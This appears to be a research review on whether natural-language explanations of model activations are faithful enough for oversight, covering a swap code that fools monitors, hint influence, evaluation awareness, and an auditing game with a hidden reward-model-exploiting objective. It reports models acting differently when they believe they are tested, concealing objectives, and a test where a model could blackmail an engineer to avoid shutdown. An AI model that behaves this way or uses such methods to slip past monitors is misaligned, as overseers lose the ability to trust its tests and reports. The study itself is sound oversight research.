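Take an NLA whose text is accurate. Alter the verbaliser so that it writes "deployed" wherever it would have written "tested", and the reverse. Then alter the reconstructor so that it swaps the words back before it reads the text. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ the swap, the altered pair computes

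$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ (\sigma^{-1} \circ \sigma) \circ V = R \circ V.$$

Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, and so is every score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations. But a monitor who takes the text at face value now believes the opposite of the truth. The argument works for any rule that rewrites texts and can be undone exactly, including one that exchanges texts at random. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a monitor will learn anything from the text. A monitor who knew about the swap would do as well as before, because what they learn depends on whether they interpret the words as the pair uses them.

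The substitution test has the same weakness. The altered pair puts the same rebuilt activation into the network and gets the same output, so it passes whenever the original pair does. But editing the text could expose the swap. If a researcher changed "deployed" to "tested" in the altered text and steered the model with the resulting difference in the rebuilt activation, the model should act more as if it were deployed, the opposite of what the edit implies.

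The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes. The training penalty for moving away from the warm-start style would work against a swap that began during reinforcement learning, but it would preserve one already present in the warm-start summaries. The proof also doesn't rule out that higher scores tend to go with more truthful text among the NLAs people actually train. Zhang and Turner's NLA with the false warm start is evidence that, in practice, higher scores can occur without more truthful text.

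### Facts about the input and facts about the processing

Some accounts are true or false because of what the conversation contains, such as "The user mentions a long ward round". Let $Y$ record whether such an account is true, $T$ be the transcript up to the chosen token, $h$ the activation there and $z$ the explanation. The transcript settles the question, so it leaves no uncertainty about $Y$. The network computes $h$ from the transcript, and the verbaliser writes $z$ from $h$ alone. Neither step can add information about the conversation, so

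$$I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T) = H(Y).$$

A perfect reader of the transcript would learn nothing more about facts like these from the explanation. Real readers may still benefit, because the explanation can make a fact easier to notice, as it did when Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about the period of a book.

Other facts concern the model's processing, such as whether the chatbot's answer depends on the user's occupation. The transcript alone doesn't settle these, because they also depend on the model's weights. Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could compute every activation from the transcript. But a monitor who doesn't know the weights can learn something about them from the activations, for example that fine-tuning has given the model a hidden tendency. An NLA could therefore give an overseer information that isn't in the conversation.

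### Choosing the true account of a conversation

Denamganaï's main experiment covers facts about the input, because researchers can check those. It used the NLAs that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 96 real chatbot conversations for the first and 93 for the second. For each conversation, Qwen2.5-7B wrote short accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. Qwen2.5-7B then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. In one conversation, the user was writing a story about shifting between realities, and in one false version the story was about time travel.

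A rival account stayed in the set only if the words it introduced were absent from the conversation. A judge model that could read the conversation also had to prefer the true account to the rival in both presentation orders. Both orders were necessary because position strongly affected the judge's choices. When it compared two true accounts, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

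Each monitor's raw score $A$ is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, but a monitor can do better than that without any evidence, because an edited sentence may sound slightly odd. To measure this effect, Denamganaï gave each monitor the evidence from a different conversation and called the result its floor, $A_{\text{floor}}$. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

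$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{1 - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

For instance, a language model that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615. With explanations of the wrong conversations it still scored 0.563, so its gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. Text about another conversation may pull a monitor towards a rival, which would put the 0.563 floor below the score with no explanation. The gain would then overstate how much the right text helps.

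In an easier version of the task, the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, so the monitor only had to identify the right conversation. The table gives the gains for Qwen. One monitor uses the NLA's reconstructor to turn the explanation and each account into activations, then picks the account whose activation is closest in direction to the explanation's. Another compares the accounts' activations with the original activation instead. The linear probe predicts a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation.

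| Monitor and its evidence | Identify the conversation | Reject altered accounts | Same, with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor, activation | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

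The explanations help a monitor identify which conversation they come from, with gains of 58% to 73%, but they barely help it reject a false account of that conversation. In the last column, only the two language-model monitors have gains statistically distinguishable from zero, so the reconstructor's 18% seems to come from the exact wording of the true accounts rather than their content. For Gemma, the language model did better with the explanations, gaining about 25% with either wording, but that is only a quarter of its gain from the transcript.

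The language model did use the explanations, since its raw score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the explanation and the true account. The near-perfect results with the transcript partly come from how the test was built, because a judge with the same transcript had already removed rivals it couldn't reject. But a much smaller model that only checks whether one text implies another also gained 63% from the transcript, so the distinguishing facts are easy to find in it.

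Both versions of the task concern semantic content. A monitor can identify the conversation from its general subject alone, but it needs particular details to reject altered accounts. The second version strictly tests semantic faithfulness only if the activation contains those details. The NLA read one activation, two tokens from the end of the conversation, while the labels came from the whole conversation up to that point. If the activation had lost the difference between trademark and copyright, a faithful explanation would omit it and the monitor would still fail.

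The probe's poor results are consistent with this, but they don't establish it. If the probe predicted its target summary perfectly, the gain would be 81%, or 60% with the true account reworded, so the summary can express most of the relevant differences. Either the activation doesn't hold those differences in a form that a linear probe can extract, or this general-purpose probe, trained on 700 conversations, wasn't good enough to extract them. The practical result is the same either way for a monitor who has only the explanation.

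### Private codes and other ways to read an activation

The table shows that the reconstructor doesn't reject false explanations well. If it and the verbaliser had developed a code for the missing details that only they can read, it should do better, because it could check explanations against those details. Denamganaï also gave Qwen's explanations to Gemma's reconstructor, which gained as much from them as Qwen's own reconstructor did. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of about 7 points either way.

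The results for Gemma's explanations were less clear. With the original wording of the true accounts, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's, which suggests the Gemma pair shares some conventions. With the reworded accounts, it did 18 points worse, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Since both NLAs are poor at rejecting false accounts, private codes can't be the main reason, but they may make some explanations harder for outsiders to use.

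A separate test on 60 conversations measured how much rewording an explanation disturbs the activation rebuilt from it, on a scale where 1 is as bad as using an explanation of something else. A typical paraphrase by another model scored 0.02, while shuffling the original words scored 0.15. But about one paraphrase in twenty scored above 0.25, and the text doesn't show which ones.

The weakness isn't specific to NLAs either. Denamganaï tried two other ways to turn activations into text:

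- **The logit lens** applies the network's final step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if it came from the last one, and lists the tokens that score highest. It needs no training. Here it listed 30 tokens.
- **An activation oracle** normally answers specific questions about activations. Denamganaï always gave it the same request, "Describe this text."

When the language-model monitor read these outputs instead of the NLA's text, it gained 2% from the logit lens for Qwen, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 7% for Gemma. The oracle was available only for Gemma. The monitor gained 19% when the oracle was applied to the same activation as the NLA, and 8% when the oracle was applied to an activation from the layer its developers normally use for testing.

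Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reported that their oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. Denamganaï's result doesn't contradict this. In those benchmarks, the oracle receives questions suited to the task, which give it information about what the listener needs. With a single generic request, it lacks that information, as the verbaliser does. The oracle also wasn't trained on the NLA's layer. Nobody has yet tested the oracle with the competing accounts included in its input.

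The oracle and Gemma's NLA also described the same activations very differently. A judge found that 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answers had no support in the NLA's text, and 84% of the concepts in the NLA's text had no support in the oracle's answers. In the examples Denamganaï read, the oracle described the conversation's content, while the NLA described the format and plan of the reply. Both could be right about the activation, but a true description of format would still give a monitor little information about content.

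### Whether a hint caused the answer

A second experiment concerns a fact about the model's processing. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one of four hints placed before the question. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, the code of a hidden grading function and an answer the model had supposedly got through unauthorised access.

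In one example, Qwen answers B without a hint. When a hint says that a professor favours D, Qwen switches to D, so the hint caused the answer. Qwen still answers B when the professor favours B, so in that case the hint changed nothing. For each transcript, the monitor has to choose between two explanations: the hint drove the answer, or the answer came from the model's own knowledge. Both transcripts show a hint for a letter followed by that letter, and only the run without the hint, which no monitor sees, shows the difference.

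This task is a form of the prediction test for pragmatic faithfulness, because the true account implies whether removing the hint would change the answer. To check that the monitors were reading their evidence, Denamganaï also asked them which of the four hints the prompt contained, a semantic question whose answer is in the transcript.

A monitor who knew the subject could have scored well in the experiment without any information about the model. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints that didn't pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. The monitor could simply attribute the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong. On one of the two sets of questions, that rule alone would score 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also reported results for cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option, using a measure on which the rule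 scores exactly 0.5.

The activations carried much of the information about whether a hint mattered. A linear probe on Qwen's activation just before the answer letter ranked a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't 73% of the time on general-knowledge questions, and 72% on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For Gemma, the figures were 87% and 76%. On general-knowledge questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, the probe reached 84%, but there were only 14 such questions. The results for Qwen are probably a little high, because Denamganaï tried the probe at nine positions on the same prompts and chose the best one. The probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the hint's influence, such as the model's uncertainty.

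The explanations conveyed almost none of this. At that position, none of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No monitor that read the explanations or compared activations through the reconstructor gained more than 8% on the causal question, and most of the gains were not clearly different from zero. The logit lens and the oracle didn't help either.

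The language model could identify the type of hint almost perfectly from the transcript, with a gain of 99% for both Qwen and Gemma. On the causal question, with the shortcut removed, its gain was 17% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma. It could have achieved these smaller gains by judging how tempting the hint looked, without knowing what happened inside either model.

Explanations taken from the end of the hint mention the hint's content whether or not the hint later affected the answer. They resemble the sentence about the doctor in this way. Just before the answer, the fault is also semantic, because the explanation leaves out some information about the hint's role that a probe can read from the activation.

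### Improved autoencoders on auditing tasks

Researchers already use NLAs to audit new models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped them find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble such audits, then changed how they trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B to see whether scores on these tests would rise.

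Several of the tasks are semantic, including the earlier questions about an author's age or native language and a book's period. Another task uses models that other researchers trained to keep a word secret. A judge tries to guess the word from the explanation. In the fabrication task, Qwen can't look something up because a tool is broken, so it invents a result without admitting it. A judge checks the explanation for phrases showing that the model represents the result as invented, such as "mock license records".

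They made four changes to the method:

- **More layers.** The verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers at once, although the reconstructor still rebuilds only one of them. For six of the secret words, explanations of an earlier layer's activation had revealed the word more often than explanations of the usual layer's.
- **Earlier positions.** A learned weighting combines the activations of all preceding tokens into one extra vector.
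- **Rewards for accuracy.** This is the reward for true claims described earlier, applied only at the end of training.
- **Averaged activations.** The verbaliser also learns to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so that covering a long transcript takes fewer explanations.

The first three together improved results on most tasks. Adding earlier positions helped with the period of a book, while rewarding accuracy somewhat worsened detection of concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Averaging over more of an invented passage made evidence of fabrication easier to find, because that evidence extends over the whole passage. But averaging diluted the secret word, which mostly appeared in explanations of one position, at the start of the reply.

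These gains matter less if the monitor is a strong model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B at inferring the age, native language and period directly from the text, so there was less for the explanations to add, as expected from the ceiling result. When the evidence is in the transcript, an overseer may benefit more from a more capable monitor than from a better NLA.

Bazzani and Mossing's hint task is pragmatic, and the changes did not improve scores on it. Qwen saw 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. A judge read the explanation at the final square and estimated whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing used 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and gave the judge 48 labelled examples so that it could learn indirect clues. The score rose in the first 100 training steps and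 then stayed flat with every version of the NLA.

They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. In support, they cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs, oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help a forecaster predict the effects of edits to a prompt. Claude Fable 5 tried to overturn that result by spending a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but found no improvement.

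Another possibility is that Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs read the activation too early. They read it at the black square itself, when the model may not yet have settled on an answer. Denamganaï's probe detected the hint's influence just before the answer but did little better than chance at the end of the hint. The comparison is loose because the models and hints differ, and in Denamganaï's prompts the hint comes before the question. A probe at the black square would show whether the hint's influence is detectable there. Moving the NLA to a later token might not be enough, since the explanations in Denamganaï's experiment left out the hint's influence even where the probe could detect it.

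The improved NLAs make a better case for semantic uses than the released ones, but they don't change the result for claims about causes. We also don't know how well a monitor could now reject closely matched false accounts, because nobody has tested this with the improved NLAs. Choosing among three historical periods is a much coarser task than choosing between trademark and copyright.

Denamganaï proposes adding a training reward for explanations that let a listener tell true accounts from false ones. Researchers can produce many true and false accounts of facts about the input, but for facts about the model's processing they need another source of labels, such as running the model again without the hint.

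When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed prompts to make a model more or less likely to think it was being tested, the NLA's mentions of testing rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that recorded only that the prompt looked artificial, or was formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. A monitor would need to reject the false accounts of what the state represents, and nobody knows how to determine which account to label as true.

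## Which kind of faithfulness oversight needs

Overseers decide whether to deploy, stop, correct or investigate a system. They might use an explanation of its internal state to learn what it believes, what it will do, or what caused something it did. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most for oversight.

### The case for knowing what the system believes

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people judge best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must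 somehow represent the tampering.

The overseer needs a fact that the predictor represents and the video hides, so only a semantically faithful explanation will do. A perfect forecast of the predictor's output would only reproduce the misleading video. The predictor uses its information about the tampering to predict what the camera will show, so the earlier objection that an unused state represents nothing doesn't apply. If people ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the honest answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

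The hard part is getting an honest answer. Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

- **The direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
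- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The two reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and people can't write reliable training answers for those cases. Training could therefore produce either reporter. If people mislabel some of the simple cases, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

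The direct translator is semantically faithful, while the human simulator is only plausible. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) start with a weakness similar to the human simulator's, because their warm-start summaries come from the text alone.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. It considers two worlds that look the same on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator has to answer identically in both. But a reward for giving different answers doesn't ensure that the answers are true. A reporter could earn the reward by saying in both worlds that the diamond is safe and varying some irrelevant detail.

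### The case for predicting behaviour

Harm comes from what a system does, and overseers can check a forecast of behaviour against events, which they can't do with a claim about a belief. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, they can also use that reasoning to forecast its behaviour without access to its activations. The reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to detect or predict the behaviour that matters. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, urges governments to ensure that model reasoning stays readable, alongside independent testing and stronger safeguards after deployment.

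There is evidence that a model's written reasoning affects what it does. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a 2025 study of covert behaviour in models, run by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Covert behaviour increased when researchers removed passages about being tested from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them. The speaker doesn't know why the effect wasn't larger, but suggests that removing the visible text may not remove all of a model's awareness of the test.

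A model can also stop writing down what it recognises. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted evaluation awareness, when a model mentions a test of its own accord, from prompted awareness, when it can tell tests from real use if asked. The two can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK AI Security Institute's figures for two versions of Claude Opus:

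| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A monitor that saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests. A monitor that sees a summary of the reasoning learns even less. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning texts showed clear awareness of a test, compared with 2.6% of the summaries. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt was trying to manipulate the model, appeared in 53% of the raw texts and 29% of the summaries.

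Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model can behave differently in evaluation-like tasks even when its written reasoning doesn't mention evaluation. They studied models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They resampled the main model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of an evaluation, and it still used type hints 7.0% more often in evaluation-like tasks. The gap in a smaller model was 65.3%. Written reasoning can therefore predict behaviour well for one model or task and poorly for another, and readers may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

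### The case for testing causes

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation needs a test that could prove it wrong. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and that convinced a commission of experts. Someone who believed that Hans could add would have predicted his taps correctly. But Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reacting to the questioner's posture. An explanation that predicts well under familiar conditions can fail when those conditions change, and overseers often have to judge what will happen after such a change.

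Written reasoning has a similar problem. Šekrst and Geld cite studies in which models often kept their answers after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. They also cite studies in which models followed a hint in the prompt but never mentioned it in their reasoning.

"Semantic and Pragmatic Faithfulness in Explanations of Model Internals" proposes three conditions for accepting an explanation as evidence. There must be a check that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. The explanation should list claims that identify the state separately from claims about what the state does. And the standard of proof should rise with the seriousness of a mistake. For exploratory work, a published error rate may be enough, but in an audit, a claim about a state's role should first have passed an intervention test. The paper also recommends treating the error rate on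 checkable claims as a minimum for claims that can't be checked. If a third of an NLA's claims about the text are false, an overseer should assume that at least a third of its claims about the model's processing are false too.

Interventions take a lot of work for each prompt, and they can't settle every question. Šekrst and Geld point out that the usual advice, to treat NLA text as a hypothesis and confirm it by other means, works worst for strategic deception and concealed objectives, where nobody knows the truth about a real model. Their own remedy has a similar problem. To check the claim that a model believes it is being tested, a researcher has to predict how the model would behave without that belief. If the model's behavior then stays the same, the result is ambiguous, as with any failed intervention.

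### A deployment decision

A simple calculation shows how much each kind of knowledge is worth. Suppose a system has behaved perfectly in a test. The benefit of deploying it is 5, the harm from misbehaviour is 100, and the value of not deploying it is 0. There is a 20% chance that the system believed during the test that it was being tested. Its behaviour in the test is the same either way, but it will misbehave in deployment with probability 0.3 if it believed this and 0.01 if it did not.

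An overseer who can't find out whether the system held this belief should expect misbehaviour with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.068,$$

so the expected value of deploying is $5 - 6.8 = -1.8$, and it is better not to deploy. An overseer who can find out would hold the system back if it had the belief, and otherwise deploy it for an expected value of $5 - 1 = 4$. The second case has a probability of 0.8, so the expected value of the whole policy is 3.2. Repeating the test would add nothing.

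If the belief has no effect, and the chance of misbehaviour is 0.01 in both cases, the overseer should deploy the system whatever it believed. Knowing the belief then doesn't help the overseer decide whether to deploy, however accurately an explanation reports it.

Most safety testing assumes that a system follows much the same policy in the test as in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls this assumption stationarity, and the example violates it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system chooses its policy according to signs of evaluation, a finite set of tests can't establish which policy it has. The paper distinguishes this strategic behaviour from a lack of robustness, where a model has overfitted to features that tests happen to share, but the calculation is the same for both.

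Real overseers are usually unsure whether the system has the belief and whether the belief matters. The next table gives the expected value of the best policy when the overseer can answer neither question, one or both. "Matters" means the belief raises the chance of misbehaviour from 0.01 to 0.3.

| Chance that the belief matters | Learn nothing | Learn whether the system has the belief | Learn whether the belief matters | Learn both |
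|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.20 | 0 | 3.20 |

When the belief has a 50% chance of mattering, a semantically faithful explanation is worth more than an experiment on the belief's effect. When the chance is 10%, the explanation alone is worth nothing, because the overseer would deploy even a system that had the belief. But the experiment adds 0.18 alone and 0.50 when combined with the explanation.

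Explanations also make mistakes. Suppose the belief does matter, and a method flags a share $t$ of systems that have it and a share $f$ of systems that don't. Deploying only unflagged systems is worth

$$-5(1-t) + 3.2(1-f).$$

Even with no false alarms, this policy is better than never deploying only if the method catches more than 36% of the systems that have the belief.

### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests

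Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this belief in Claude Opus 4.6, including cases where the model didn't mention a test. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated an explanation of the activation at each one. A grader model checked whether each explanation referred to an evaluation, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of its 50 explanations did. On 186 explanations that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

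Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers made three changes that ought to affect the belief:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of ordinary use.
- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a vector obtained by comparing a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing with a matched prompt that didn't.
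- **Realistic wording.** For 11 evaluations, Claude rewrote the prompts to sound like real requests. A chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as a rough noise level. The rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary users of its chatbot.

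The other two changes also had the expected effects. In all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. Realistic wording never raised it, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

The any-of-50 rule makes these percentages hard to interpret. If a share $p$ of tokens produce a flagged explanation, and the tokens are independent, the share of flagged transcripts is

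$$1 - (1-p)^{50}.$$

If one token in a thousand is flagged, 5% of transcripts contain a flagged token. At six in a thousand, 26% do. This calculation assumes that tokens in the same transcript are independent, which they aren't, but a small change in how often the NLA mentions evaluations could still change the headline figure a lot.

The rule can also miss cases where the model is aware that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, and even explanations of tokens next to the open mention didn't refer to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure can compare evaluations but can't give the probability that the model believes it is being tested. An overseer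 therefore can't tell whether the rule would catch the 36% of cases that the deployment example requires.

Šekrst and Geld's objection, that the state may record only that a prompt looks artificial, is strongest against the first and third comparisons, because evaluation prompts are usually more artificial than real ones and the rewriting changed exactly that. The steering vector came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing, so its effect is harder to attribute to artificial wording. But it shows only that the idea of testing appears in the NLA's explanations when researchers add it to the state, not that the state already contained it. The state may also record only that a conversation is about evaluations, as in the two false alarms. "Artificial" may itself cover several features. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depended on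 how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

A better test would keep the wording the same and change only whether the model has reason to think it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues did something close to this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most talk of evaluations from its reasoning, so the sign served to mark awareness that the model didn't state. When a system prompt identified it as one of these models, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%. The questions were the same, so their wording can't fully explain the difference, although the model might have just been following the prompt.

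The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that preceded it, using tools built on the original model. They scored each tool by how often it ranked a response with the sign above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The best versions had these median scores over four sets of prompts:

| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model may be disposed to produce | 0.72 |
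| Activation oracle | 0.63 |

They didn't test an NLA. The sign also tracks one kind of awareness much more closely than another. It appeared often on exam-like questions but on only 5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench safety benchmark, where an overseer would most want to detect suspicion. When the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%.

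### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In the deployment example, deploying is worthwhile if the chance of misbehaviour is below 5%, so knowing the belief affects the decision only if the belief raises the chance above that. Evidence from 2026 suggests that awareness affects behaviour, but the size of the effect varies widely between models and tests.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the system card Anthropic published with the model, which reports "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour when researchers suppressed the model's representations of being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar experiment. Suppressing awareness made Mythos Preview cooperate more with human misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed,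 it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. These results suggest that the original test scores were somewhat too favourable, but that the models' good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the tests.

Results for other models are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which steering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour in a direction that depended on the model. Another study found that adding or removing written statements of this awareness changed open models' answers only slightly, if at all.

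Part of the disagreement may come from treating all evaluation awareness as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning in which the model thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from reasoning in which it thinks the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. To test whether the reasoning caused this difference, the researchers inserted such remarks into reasoning that had mentioned no test, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction. An overseer given only the explanation "The model believes it is being tested" could not predict which way the answer would change.

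A weak intervention can also hide an effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that adding an awareness direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once made the model worse at distinguishing tests from real use. Its score fell from 0.676 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. This drop was about seven times larger than the drop from intervening at any single layer, and a comparable random intervention had no such effect.

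Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' internal representations with their responses. In six open models, a probe could distinguish honesty-benchmark prompts from ordinary chats. Yet at least 93.9% of responses to the benchmark showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which ones did. The highest correlation, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, is not as weak as it looks, because only about 5% of that model's responses showed any awareness, and even a probe that ranked all of them first would have reached only about 0.39. For four of the six models, however, a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

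Steering along the probe's direction raised the average awareness score of responses by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in the four models where it was tried. So the direction can make a model talk about being tested, even though it poorly predicts when the model will do so without steering. The experiment didn't measure whether steering also changes how the model behaves.

### An auditing game with a concealed objective

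In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and others try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams of researchers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target.

The target's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, the auditor had to show that the target had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list its odd habits.

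According to Anthropic, an auditor without access to the target's training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to show one of its habits, ran the NLA on the response and found text about "known reward model biases".

This is a good result for semantic faithfulness, since the useful information was something the target knew and didn't say. Three features of the experiment limit what an overseer can infer from it:

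- The researchers trained the NLA on general text, but both halves started as copies of the target, so they had inherited its knowledge of the invented study.
- The choice of layer mattered a great deal. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models.
- The grader for earlier versions of the game gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit it. This may have been fairer, but it also favours tools like NLAs.

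The NLA didn't significantly increase how many odd habits the auditor found. It also didn't help when the auditor could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents. The auditor usually found these documents almost at once by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the researchers describe the NLA as almost a distraction from that strategy.

### Matching explanations to decisions

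A live alarm has to classify each output quickly, so accurate predictions matter more than a true account of the model's beliefs. A probe that reacts to a side effect of misbehaviour is enough, as long as the side effect keeps appearing. NLA text is poorly suited for this. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens. The text can also leave out information that a probe could use with little compute, as it did with the influence of hints on multiple-choice answers. An alarm based on a correlation may stop working without notice when users, prompts or the model change, so overseers need to keep testing it on new cases of the behaviour they want to catch.

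An overseer deciding whether a test result is valid needs to know what the model believed and whether that belief affected its behaviour. NLA text or a probe can suggest which tests the model recognised as tests. Researchers can then suppress that awareness, run the test again and compare the behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the original result may not hold in deployment. No change is reassuring only if the intervention has a clear effect elsewhere. Explanations that specify what the model thinks is being tested would be particularly useful, because models respond very differently to tests of ability and tests of boundaries.

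The search for a dormant objective depends most on semantic faithfulness. An objective that hasn't yet affected any output can't improve predictions on ordinary prompts, just as the user's occupation doesn't improve predictions of answers about paracetamol. False leads are tolerable at this stage, because investigators can follow them up, but an empty search proves little. Suppose an overseer gives a model a 10% chance of having a concealed objective, and an audit would find it 13% of the time. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to

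$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.87}{0.1 \times 0.87 + 0.9} \approx 8.8\%.$$

Once a search finds a candidate objective, the overseer's question becomes the pragmatic one of when that objective would start to affect behaviour. To find out, researchers can look for prompts or interventions that make the model act on it.

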